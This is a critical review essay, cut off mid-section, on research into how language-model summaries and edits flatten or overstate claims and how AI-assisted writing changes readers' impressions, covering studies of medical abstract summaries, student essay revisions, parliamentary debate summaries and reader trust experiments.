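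Behind this is a comparison of how people and language models arrive at a judgment. Quattrociocchi and colleagues divide the process into seven stages and find a difference at each:

| Difference | People | Language models, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social contact | Start from text |
| Parsing | Make out objects, people and intentions | Split text into tokens |
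| Experience | Draw on memories, learned concepts and an intuitive sense of physics and psychology | Draw on statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have goals, emotions and values | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes and about what would have happened otherwise | Depend on correlations in text |
| Metacognition | Notice their own uncertainty and can withhold judgment | Always produce an output |
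| Value | Have their identity, morals and reputation at stake | Predict likely words, with nothing at stake |

The second row is a fact about how the systems work. Other rows are open to dispute, especially the one on metacognition. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that models have no internal signal of uncertainty, but *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) found that large models could predict fairly well which questions they would answer correctly. Many systems now also search for documents or run code. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that these additions make a system more convincing without making it more knowledgeable. That seems too strong for code, because when a program's result replaces a different number in the draft, the correction comes from a calculation rather than from plausible wording.

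The claim about readers doesn't depend on who is right about the machines. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that epistemia persists even when every answer is accurate, because the harm comes from skipping the evaluation. Accuracy scores therefore can't count against the theory. Testing it requires evidence about what readers do, especially whether they evaluate less when they get a finished answer than when they get a list of documents.

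### Six models rate the news

Quattrociocchi's group has run experiments on epistemia, but these examine the models' judgments rather than the effect on users. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (*PNAS*, 2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues compared six models' credibility ratings of news outlets with ratings from experts and from people who followed the same procedure as the models. The models' ratings often matched the experts', but the researchers suggest that the models may have relied on word associations and statistical expectations instead of reasoning about each outlet.

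*Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), an earlier version of the study, covers three models from 2024 and describes the first task in more detail. The researchers collected homepage text from 2,302 English-language news sites that NewsGuard, a company that employs people to assess news outlets, had rated reliable or unreliable. They gave each model the text without defining reliability and asked for a label and the keywords that supported it. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini labelled 33% of those unreliable.

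A second rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check, also has a middle category. The models labelled over 90% of its high-credibility sites reliable and over 90% of its low-credibility sites unreliable. But GPT-4o mini labelled 75% of the middle group unreliable, and Llama 3.1 labelled 66%. All three models also labelled reliable right-leaning sites unreliable more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Their keywords for reliable sites included "neutral tone" and "transparency", and their keywords for unreliable sites included "sensationalism" and "conspiracy".

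We would expect this result from a system that relies on typical vocabulary, which would do well on clear cases and badly on mixed ones. But the models saw only a homepage, while NewsGuard also considers things like correction policies, which a homepage may not show. The keywords are also weak evidence, because a model generates them like any other text and they may not reflect how it reached the label.

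In the last experiment in Sapienza University's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, models and people both had to gather information before deciding. The paper reports that the people used rhetorical, stylistic and emotional criteria, while the models relied on structural features and on words associated with reputation or ideology. Because the people also judged partly by style, the contrast between human evaluation and machine plausibility is less sharp than the theory suggests.

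The study tests models rather than readers. Its human participants rated news sites, and the researchers did not measure whether people check less when they read AI-written text, which has to be settled by experiments on readers' trust. At most, the study shows that a model's rating can agree with an expert's without being based on the same grounds. This matters to anyone who uses the model's rating in place of the expert's.

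The publicity for the study is a small example of flattening, whether or not AI wrote it. Loru and colleagues say that models "may rely" on word associations. Sapienza University's news item drops the "may": "LLMs are based on lexical associations, not critical reasoning". In Scientific American, one of the researchers writes that models often match human responses "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning".

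### Value judgments that read like facts

A reader can also accept a value judgment without noticing it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model applies a single interpretation to a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the discussion in which people would normally argue over its meaning.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a manager who gives a model a stack of CVs and asks which candidate is the most qualified. "Qualified" could refer to productivity, leadership or getting on with the team. Suppose Ana has the best sales record and Ben has held a difficult team together. The answer "Ben is the most qualified candidate" depends on a decision that teamwork matters more than sales, but it reads like a finding about Ben. If asked, the manager might have put sales first, but she thinks she is deferring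 to an objective assessment. The researchers call this "normative smuggling".

Epistemic vigilance does little to protect her, because everything the answer says about Ben may be true and so nothing in it conflicts with what she knows. She would have to notice that the answer omits that Ana is more qualified by a different, equally reasonable standard. She could ask the model to list the possible meanings of "qualified", but only if it occurred to her that there was more than one.

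Hiring committees also settle the meaning of vague terms every day, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons to treat models differently. First, one system can settle the same term for a very large number of people. Second, when courts or professional bodies fix a meaning, they follow a known procedure, with named authors and some way to appeal. Third, people perhaps treat another person's answer as material for their own thinking but a model's as the final word. Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer this third reason tentatively, and it is a claim about readers that needs evidence.

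Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite an experiment by He and colleagues, in which several models applied the same written principles to the same scenarios. The models disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what counts as "humanity's benefit". Someone who consulted only one model would see one reading and no sign of the others. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that agreement between the models would not solve the problem, because it could make a contestable choice look like the only correct one. They do not object to every such choice, because a model often has to pick an interpretation to be useful.

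### From readers to institutions

*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) extends the worry to courts, universities and the press. Hartzog and Silbey, both law professors at Boston University, call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions".

1. Institutions work because the people in them build up expertise, make decisions that others can question, and share a purpose. They last only while insiders and outsiders believe in that work.
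2. AI output looks accurate and saves money, so institutions hand tasks over to it.
3. When the output is right, staff lose practice and stop passing on what they know. When it is wrong, somebody has to repair it or the errors spread.
4. Handing over decisions hides moral choices inside a system, where the people affected cannot see or contest them.
5. People who deal with AI instead of each other get worse at handling disagreement and lose their sense of common purpose.
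6. Institutions therefore become rigid, lose legitimacy and fail.

The first step is mostly conceptual. It draws on a long tradition in sociology about what institutions are, and a reader can accept it without data on AI. The second and third steps need evidence. For loss of skill, Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey in which office workers described their own critical thinking when using AI, but self-reports cannot show whether a skill has declined. The third step also requires measuring the size of the losses and gains, because an institution may be better off if its staff lose some practice at a task but make far fewer mistakes overall.

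The fourth step is the strongest and is largely conceptual. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a judge who passes an unusually long sentence and explains that an AI system calculated the optimal length in a way nobody can describe. We don't need an experiment to see that the defendant can't answer reasons nobody can state. We would need evidence to know how often courts do anything like this, though, and the argument doesn't apply to a system whose reasons people can inspect and dispute.

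For the fifth step, they cite a survey about "workslop", AI output that creates more work for whoever receives it. Of the recipients, 54% thought the sender less creative and 42% less trustworthy. This is evidence that recipients were irritated with colleagues, not that they were isolated. It also suggests that they noticed the work was poor, which is some evidence against the idea that people accept polished text without examining it.

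The sixth step has the least evidence, although it needs the most because it is a causal forecast about whole institutions. Hartzog and Silbey make this forecast for AI used as designed, even in the best deployments. They expect DOGE, the Trump administration's "Department of Government Efficiency", to be a textbook case. But DOGE's officials set out to automate as much of government as they could, so it is hard to separate the effect of the technology from the effect of that policy.

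Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, argues that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with courts, universities and newspapers as they ought to work. He makes this argument in the abstract of his reply, which appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* A person who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect AI help and no help. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the exchange for Jotwell, adds that hierarchy and commitment to institutional roles were weakening well before AI, and calls AI an accelerant on a house already on fire. He also reports that Perlman drafted the reply with help from the AI model Claude. Readers can assess Perlman's argument without knowing that, because his reasoning is in the text.

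### Prose was uniform before AI

One objection is that if uniform prose weakened people's judgment, the damage would have been visible decades ago. Civil servants wrote in one official style long before chatbots existed. Speechwriters and press officers have always written polished words for other people to use, and drug companies have paid professional writers to draft medical articles that academic physicians then signed.

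Official prose is uniform but usually hard to read, so research on processing fluency gives no reason to expect people to find it especially believable. Ghostwriting is a much closer precedent for AI-assisted text. It produces smooth prose from which readers may learn nothing about the person whose name is on it, and the medical cases show that this could mislead readers without any AI.

AI is mainly cheaper and more widely available than a ghostwriter. Ghostwriters cost money, so most students and small journals never had one, and readers could still learn something from the unevenness of most of what they read. A ghostwriter can also ask a client what a sentence means, or refuse to write it. These are differences of degree, and a theory that depends on them can't predict much until someone measures how much unevenness is left and how much readers were using it. The objection therefore refutes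 the claim that AI has created a new kind of problem, but AI may still have made an old one much more common.

### When it is rational to defer

Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it can be more rational to accept an expert's view than to think a question through yourself. Suppose a reader judges claims correctly 80% of the time and a source is correct 95% of the time. She reduces her errors from 20 in 100 to 5 by deferring to the source. If an AI system is that much more accurate than she is, it is reasonable for her to accept what it writes without checking, and "epistemia" seems too harsh a term for what she is doing, which is ordinary trust.

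The arithmetic is sound, but she has to know that the source is right 95% of the time. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, described evidence that a novice can use to judge this without mastering the subject, such as credentials, signs of bias, agreement among other experts, and track records. For example, a person who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse arrives on the predicted day. So a reader can have good reason to trust a source without being able to evaluate the claim in front of her, but she still needs to be able to evaluate some evidence of the source's reliability.

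How much she can learn from a track record depends on how good she is at spotting mistakes. Suppose she checks *n* randomly chosen claims from a source whose error rate is *e*, and notices a fraction *d* of the mistakes she meets. Her chance of finding no mistakes at all is

(1 − d·e)ⁿ.

If she notices every mistake (d = 1) and the source is wrong 5% of the time, the chance of 59 clean checks in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. About 60 clean checks are therefore decent evidence that the error rate is below 5%. If she notices only half the mistakes, the same record is evidence only that the error rate is below 10%. If she notices none, every check will look clean whatever the error rate.

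Most people sensibly rely on other people's checks instead of making their own, but somebody still has to be able to make them. If everyone defers to the same system, no one is left to check it. Agreement among sources can also mislead. Goldman points out that extra experts add little if they are repeating one of them. Similarly, ten articles that all took a claim from the same model are not ten independent confirmations of it.

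Reliability on one kind of task doesn't guarantee reliability on another. In *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, Jing (2026) uses the term "standing substitution" for treating a genuine pass on a limited test as proof of something larger. In Jing's example, every citation in a historical report is real and every fact checks out, but the report just repeats another historian's view as its main causal claim and omits evidence against it in the original documents. Jing proposes that such a report come with a public record that lets readers return to those documents, separate facts from inferences, and see who answers for the conclusion and what would make them withdraw it. To find the missing evidence with that record, readers would still need to know the period or find someone who does.

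## Text comparisons: what AI summaries and edits do to the claims in a source

A direct way to look for flattening is to have a model summarise or edit a text that people wrote, then score how the result differs from the original. Scorers only compare the two texts, so they don't have to decide whether the original's claims are true. This method measures texts, so it cannot show whether the changes led readers to believe too much.

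### Scoring a summary for overgeneralization

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, testing the newest in March 2025. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from journals that cover many sciences, such as *Nature*. The other 600 were summaries of 100 full-length reports of clinical studies.

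They searched each text's statements of results for three kinds of broad claim. The first was generics, which are claims about a whole category with no indication of how much of it they cover, as in "parental warmth is protective". The second was results in the present tense ("lowers" instead of "lowered"), which imply that a finding holds beyond the people studied. The third was recommendations for what doctors or officials should do. They classed a text's conclusions as generalized if it contained at least one such claim, and as restricted otherwise. Two researchers coded the texts, and a third, who didn't know where the texts came from, recoded 100 of them and mostly agreed with the original coding.

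One abstract reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The version generated by Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option for improving glycaemic control in youths" with the disease. It omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim of safety that the original conclusion did not make.

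Other changes are much smaller. Where a source found that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of early heartbeat, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The scoring treats this change of tense the same way as the dulaglutide summary. Summaries rarely added recommendations. Given a plain request, GPT-4 Turbo introduced 51 generics and 41 present-tense claims in its summaries of the 200 abstracts, but only 5 recommendations.

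### What the models did to medical abstracts

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had generalized conclusions. The table shows how many summaries had them for each of the six models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested with all three of their prompts.

| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
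| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

The study's best-known result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralized in 26 to 73% of cases. Those figures come from subtracting the 20 original abstracts from the counts in the table. The low figure is 46 − 20, for DeepSeek with a plain request, and the high figure is 93 − 20, for Llama 3.3 when told to avoid inaccuracies. Both are net increases on medical abstracts, not the share of AI summaries in general that are wrong.

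The net figure slightly understates how much changed, because broadened and narrowed claims cancel out. Given a plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 80 abstracts with restricted conclusions and narrowed 3 of the other 20. Llama 3.3 broadened 71 of the 80. Broadening removes the limits on individual conclusions and also hides differences between texts. The wording of the originals distinguished 20 broad conclusions from 80 restricted ones, but 89 of Llama's 100 summaries made broad claims.

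By the same scoring, summaries of the abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and similar journals had generalized conclusions about as often as the abstracts themselves. Subtracting the medical counts from the totals shows that 88 of these 100 abstracts already had generalized conclusions, which left little room for an increase. With a plain request, 91 of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries had them, as did 88 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's, 86 of Claude 2's and 83 of Llama 2's. The newer models summarised only medical abstracts.

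The medical result may therefore be less alarming than it looks. Leading medical journals prefer the past tense for results, and general science journals evidently don't, so some of what the study counts as overgeneralization may be a model changing one house style to another. That would explain the coffee example but not the dulaglutide one, and the published counts don't separate the two kinds of case. A change of style can still do harm, because the medical convention exists to keep a result tied to the people in the trial.

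Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries had generalized conclusions in 40 cases, twice as many as the abstracts, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Newer models did worse overall, although ChatGPT-4.5, the most recent OpenAI model in the study, did much better than ChatGPT-4o, with 41 cases compared with 65. Companies have since replaced all ten models, and the trend is too uneven to predict how their successors behave.

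### Asking for accuracy

In this study, telling models not to "introduce any inaccuracies" roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion compared with a plain request (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Someone worried about overgeneralization would probably give that kind of instruction. Generalized conclusions rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

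Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that this resembles what happens when people are told not to think of a pink elephant and then think of one. The pooled effect only just passed their threshold for significance, and they tested only one wording. A user could instead ask for something specific, such as keeping the past tense, the dose and the number of patients. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers build in an instruction to use the past tense, but they didn't test one. Setting the models' randomness to zero reduced the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%, though many chatbots don't let ordinary users change that setting.

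### People exaggerate too

Peters and Chin-Yee cite several studies showing that scientists, reporters and press officers overstate research findings, and they themselves found generalized conclusions in 88 of 100 abstracts. To compare the models with human writers, they used *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new research for other experts, and which had covered all 100 of the full-length articles. The human summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalized conclusions. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the human ones (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

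An odds ratio of 4.85 does not mean that AI summaries overgeneralize almost five times as often. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose, to pick a number, that 30% of the human summaries had generalized conclusions. Their odds would be 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 4.85 gives 2.08, which corresponds to

2.08 / (1 + 2.08) ≈ 68%.

That is still a big gap, but it is a bit more than double, not five times. The figure also pools very different models. GPT-4 Turbo's odds, when it was accessed through its programming interface, were about twice the human odds, while DeepSeek's were about 29 times the human odds. The comparison did not include Claude, which stayed closest to the originals on abstracts.

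These models overgeneralized more than careful human summarisers did, but they may not overgeneralize more than press releases do. *Journal Watch** writers have no reason to oversell a trial, whereas university press officers want coverage, and Peters and Chin-Yee say that press offices may overgeneralize more often. A hospital that replaces expert digests with a chatbot therefore probably gets less careful summaries, though a newspaper might get better ones by asking a chatbot to summarise the paper instead of copying the press release.

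### Who reads a generic as a broad claim

The scoring assumes that "statins reduce cardiovascular events" is a broader claim than "statins reduced cardiovascular events in this trial". In *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025), laypeople judged statements like the first to be more generalizable and more credible than most scientists did, and two AI systems, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, rated them higher still. Scientists could reply that everyone in the field knows what the short version means, but readers outside the field may take it more broadly.

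The scientists' reply therefore works only among scientists. A researcher can write a generic with unstated limits in mind, but a patient may read it as applying more widely. The models' ratings also suggest that summaries of summaries could broaden a claim further, because a system that interprets a generic in its broadest sense could restate it in an even broader form. This is an inference, since judging a statement is a different task from rewriting it. The laypeople's ratings also don't show how readers would understand a whole summary, where other sentences may restore some of the limits.

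### Editing essays

A summary has to leave things out, so some loss of detail is inevitable. A grammar correction doesn't, which makes editing a stricter test. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku), so they could compare each model's revision with what the author actually did. (The paper also reports a 100-person writing experiment and an analysis of peer reviews.)

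The models received five instructions: improve the essay generally, make only minimal edits, correct only the grammar, complete the essay, or expand it. Even when told to make minimal edits, they changed far more than the students did. With that instruction, they cut pronouns by 31 to 56% and increased adjectives by 40 to 87%, whereas students revising their own work typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models' general revisions also had 37 to 54% more positive words and 24 to 38% more negative ones.

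A grammar correction can change what a text claims. A student wrote that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku's correction reversed the reason, saying that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America is not ready, although the reason now counts against it, and made that conclusion firmer by removing "perhaps".

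In another essay, the student listed four objections to self-driving cars, including that accidents would still happen and that the cars sometimes can't make a decision, before concluding in favour of them. GPT-5 mini, asked for a general revision, kept the conclusion but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. Without the specific objections, readers mostly have to trust the author's conclusion instead of weighing the rival claims themselves.

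In the grammar-only condition, the models received an instruction to fix only the grammar along with expert comments on claims, evidence, reasoning and wording, so the two conflicted. This conflict can't be the whole explanation, because Abdulhai and colleagues also ran the models without the comments and found that the comments made the essays less alike. But a person who pastes in a paragraph and asks for a grammar check is giving the model a simpler task than the one this condition tested.

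### What distance between embeddings can show

The main evidence in the essay study is a measurement of distance. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that texts on similar subjects with similar wording get similar vectors. A common measure of how close two vectors *a* and *b* are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

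Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Abdulhai and colleagues reduced the vectors to two dimensions and drew an arrow from each draft to its revision. The arrows for students' revisions were short and pointed in all directions, while those for the models' revisions were long and pointed the same way, into an area that contained no student's essay.

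This is good evidence that the models made large, similar changes to the essays, but much weaker evidence that they changed what the essays claimed. The vector may barely change when an edit drops "perhaps", which matters a lot to a claim, and it can change a lot when a formal paragraph replaces a chatty one that makes the same claims.

In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) use an invented debate about office spending as a demonstration. John supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul calls it a waste of money, and Ringo wants pastries. They scored four summaries with BERTScore, a standard measure that uses embeddings to match the words of one text with those of another. They then extracted what each summary said about each speaker and scored that against the speaker's own words.

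| Summary | Whole debate | Speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's views swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

On the usual measure, a summary that swaps the two sides of the argument scores higher than an accurate paraphrase. Scoring by speaker ranks the paraphrase higher, but only slightly. Finding out whether edits reverse claims therefore requires reading the claims, or having someone code them as Peters and Chin-Yee did. The main text of the essay study gives examples of reversed and softened claims but no count of them, so it doesn't show how often a grammar check changes an argument.

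### Debates in the European Parliament

Cunningham and colleagues applied their speaker-by-speaker method to 2,000 summaries that five models wrote of 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. The order of speaking affected what the summaries reported about members. Two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, left out many of the speakers from the middle of a debate. Two Claude models favoured early speakers. GPT-5 treated speakers most evenly, but it also slightly favoured early ones.

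The summaries also represented members who spoke languages other than English less well, even when the model worked from the official English translation, so the translation may have caused some of the loss. They represented left-of-centre parties better than others, mainly because they omitted less of what those parties' members said, rather than because they misreported less of it.

Telling the model to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change the effect of speaking order. The effect shrank considerably, however, when the model first summarised each speech under fixed headings (issue, position, argument, proposal) and then combined the results by heading. At least some of the loss therefore comes from how people use the models and can be fixed.

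An even-handed list of speakers can still misrepresent how contested a proposal was. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, tried to measure this by mapping which arguments in a debate support or attack each provision of a resolution. Each provision gets a strength between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means that the two sides balance:

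strength = 0.5 + 0.5 × (support − attack)

Every argument starts with a weight of 0.2, which other arguments can raise or lower. Two arguments on the same side with weights *a* and *b* have a combined weight of a + b − ab. Suppose two members speak for a provision and two speak against it, and none of them responds to another's argument. Each side then has a combined weight of 0.36, and the strength is 0.5. If a summary leaves out both opponents, the strength rises to 0.68, even though everything left in the summary is accurate.

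In a debate on globalisation, one provision called for the EU to continue the Better Regulation programme. Its strength was 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in a summary by Claude Sonnet and 0.89 in one by the smaller Claude Haiku. The Haiku summary kept three arguments for the provision and one against it. No provision in the Haiku summary was within 0.1 of its original strength, compared with 40% of those in the Sonnet summary. Both summaries had a BERTScore of 0.84.

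This was a trial of a rough method on two debates, so the size of the distortion is uncertain. Claude Haiku 4.5 also did the mapping, and in a test it matched human coders' labels only 68% of the time, while the coders agreed with each other about 77% of the time. It counted the argument that Europe must invest in education, research and innovation as support for Better Regulation, though that argument has little to do with the provision. The omission of opponents is easier to verify, because anyone can compare the attacks listed in the two summaries, and Sonnet's lists six.

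### A public consultation on AI

Canada's government asked the public about its AI strategy in 2025 and received more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. Officials used several language models to sort the responses, with human review at several stages, and drew on the results to draft the published summaries. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) compared the summary on education with about 2,500 of the original submissions and the summary on trust with about 2,750.

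Mahajan gave each participant a coverage score, which is the cosine similarity between their submission and the closest of the summary's six sentences. Participants who scored more than one standard deviation below the average were counted as excluded, which was 16.9% of them on education and 15.3% on trust. These percentages mean very little, because about 16% of values in any bell-shaped distribution fall that far below the average, and an excellent summary could produce the same figure.

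The differences between groups are more informative. Mahajan sorted the submissions into clusters by similarity. The method counted 88% of a cluster that distrusted technology and its oversight as excluded, and 79% of one that criticised educational technology, but nobody in the clusters on workforce skills or on building public trust in AI. Mahajan concludes that the summaries filtered out dissent. But the pattern has exceptions. Under 1% of a cluster sceptical of AI in education counted as excluded, while half of a cluster calling for transparency and regulation did.

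Mahajan also found that six randomly chosen submissions covered the public's views better on average than the six official sentences, by about two standard deviations. But submissions resemble each other in style as well as content, which favours them over official prose. Mahajan acknowledges the underlying problem with the example of "AI will destroy the teaching profession" and "concerns about job displacement", which are some distance apart as embeddings even though the second may be a fair generalisation of the first. The second also loses the first's certainty and alarm, and the score can't show whether it is better described as a fair generalisation or a flattened version.

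The closer readings are more useful for that, even though a model (GPT-4o mini) did them. It classified 15 of the 20 concepts found in both the education submissions and the summary as preserved, and 5 as softened. The softened concepts mostly concerned urgency, opposition and risk. The model also flagged a sentence in the summary reporting that people wanted critical thinking emphasised over narrow technical training. The participants whose submissions were closest to that sentence had made a more radical demand, that the humanities replace AI-focused training.

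None of these studies isolates the effect of AI. Mahajan attributes the gaps to the way language models summarise, but officials wrote the final text and may have played down objections themselves. This study and the two parliamentary studies have no summaries written by people alone for comparison, so they can show that a summary lost something but not that a clerk would have kept it.

### Documents that assign blame

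Softening would matter most in reports on who was responsible for a failure or an injustice, but the evidence on such reports is limited. *Narrative Flattening*, a blog post on jmason.ie, quotes Katryna Peart, who tested chatbots by asking them about civic documents from the United States and Britain. She reports that the chatbots added balance and talk of healing to accountability documents that had deliberately excluded both. She gives no counts, and the quoted passages don't compare the original wording of any such document with a chatbot's version.

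In her more detailed British example, the AI systems instead made vague statements firmer, much as the medical summaries did with cautious ones. In its plan for 2023 to 2027, Somerset Council says it will "strive to develop an inclusive culture", but gives no targets or dates. All four systems she tested turned such aspirations into lists of commitments. Microsoft's Copilot listed a commitment to "co-design" with communities, a phrase that Peart says appears nowhere in the plan. A resident who relied on this output could end up holding the council to commitments that it did not make.

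Softening blame and making promises firmer are compatible, because both make an unusual document more like others of its type. This is a plausible guess about a handful of chatbot answers, and researchers could test it fairly easily. They could ask several models and experienced officials to summarise the same inquiry reports, then count how many of the people and bodies found at fault are named in each summary.

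## Experiments with writers and readers

A summary that drops a caveat can only mislead people who read it, so experiments also need to test the effect on readers. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) gave readers paragraphs of political opinion that the same people had written alone or produced with AI, and asked what the writers seemed to be like. The project's five studies show what readers infer from prose about a writer's confidence, knowledge and background, which can affect what readers believe. They can't show whether readers judge evidence well, because opinions have no right answers to check against.

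### The same people with and without AI

In the main study, 1,501 British adults each responded to three political proposals, such as making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each one, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Then one of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) wrote a paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the full text. The writers could edit the result until it reflected their opinion.

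Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. Choosing the AI version saved them no effort, because they had already written their own paragraph. In about half of the cases where they preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better.

Another 10,017 people, who did not know that AI was involved, rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes. The researchers left out the 16% of cases where the writer preferred the unaided paragraph, because those writers would presumably not have used the AI version. The table gives some of the average differences on scales from 0 to 100.

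| How the writer or paragraph seemed | Change with AI assistance |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Relevant | +8.7 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Readers also took the AI-assisted writers to be better educated and richer, and more often assumed that English was their first language.

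These averages combine very different kinds of help. When the model had only the agreement rating and had to come up with the reasons, ratings changed by an average of 10.5 points across the 20 attributes with 0–100 scales. When it had a complete paragraph to improve, they changed by 6.0 points. The table therefore probably overstates the effect of asking a chatbot to polish a finished draft. Overall, the three models changed ratings by almost the same amount.

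### Hesitant writers start to sound sure

AI raised perceived confidence much more for writers whose own paragraphs seemed less confident. Writers at the 10th percentile gained 18.3 points, compared with 2.6 points for those at the 90th.

Suppose readers scored the hesitant writer's own paragraph at 40 for confidence and the assured writer's at 85 (these starting scores are invented, but the gains are real). With AI, the two score 58.3 and 87.6. The gap shrinks from 45 points to about 29, although neither writer's own confidence has changed. Across all paragraphs, the spread of perceived confidence ratings (their standard deviation) fell from 24.1 to 20.5. Ratings became more alike on 22 of the 29 attributes.

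Some of the contrast between hesitant and assured writers would appear even without AI. About ten readers rated each paragraph, so a very low score is partly bad luck, and a second paragraph by the same writer would tend to score closer to the average. Such luck can't explain why the ratings as a whole became less spread out. The scale's upper limit may partly explain it, because writers who already scored 90 had little room to rise.

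AI can flatten differences in confidence between texts. A tentative paragraph used to be a hint that its author was unsure, perhaps because she hadn't thought about the issue much or saw good arguments on the other side. Once AI makes most paragraphs sound fairly sure, a reader of a confident one can't easily tell whether its author holds the view firmly or had a vague leaning that a model wrote up.

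On balance, AI assistance made readers' impressions of the writers less accurate. Röttger and colleagues found this by comparing the impressions with the writers' ratings of themselves. Some people hold firm views but write about them clumsily, and AI may have given readers a more accurate impression of them by making them sound as sure as they are.

How much that matters depends on how useful the information was. People are often confident and wrong, so readers who stop using an author's confidence to judge a political opinion may not judge it any worse. In a research paper, a hedge often reflects something definite, such as a small sample, so losing it would do more damage. This experiment didn't test that kind of hedge.

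### More trust and more persuasion

Two later studies with new readers tested whether these impressions affect what people do and think. In the first, 802 readers played a trust game. In each round, they had 20p and could give any part of it to a paragraph's author, who would supposedly receive three times that amount and decide how much to send back. Readers gave AI-assisted authors 1.56p more on average than unaided authors. In the second study, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the unaided ones.

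The effects on trust and persuasion were both larger where AI had changed readers' impressions most. For the most distorted pairs of paragraphs, readers gave AI-assisted authors 2.49p more and were persuaded by 2.87 points more. For the least distorted pairs, they gave 0.58p more, and persuasion did not differ significantly. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the distortion itself seems to be responsible. But they sorted existing pairs by distortion, and AI changes weak paragraphs more than strong ones. The high-distortion group therefore probably contains many poor unaided paragraphs, and a good human editor might have improved their persuasiveness just as much.

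The results also don't show that readers made a mistake, since a more informative paragraph may be a good reason to change one's mind. The trust game can't show this either, because no real author decided how much to return. The researchers paid every reader one and a half times what that reader had given, so the game couldn't show whether people who sound better with AI are less honest than they seem.

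### Warnings, instructions and reranking

Writers did not want all of these changes. When asked how they would feel about AI making their writing clearer, they gave an average rating of 80.8 out of 100, where 100 meant complete acceptance. The average was 35.0 for AI making them seem more politically extreme, yet they kept approving paragraphs that did so.

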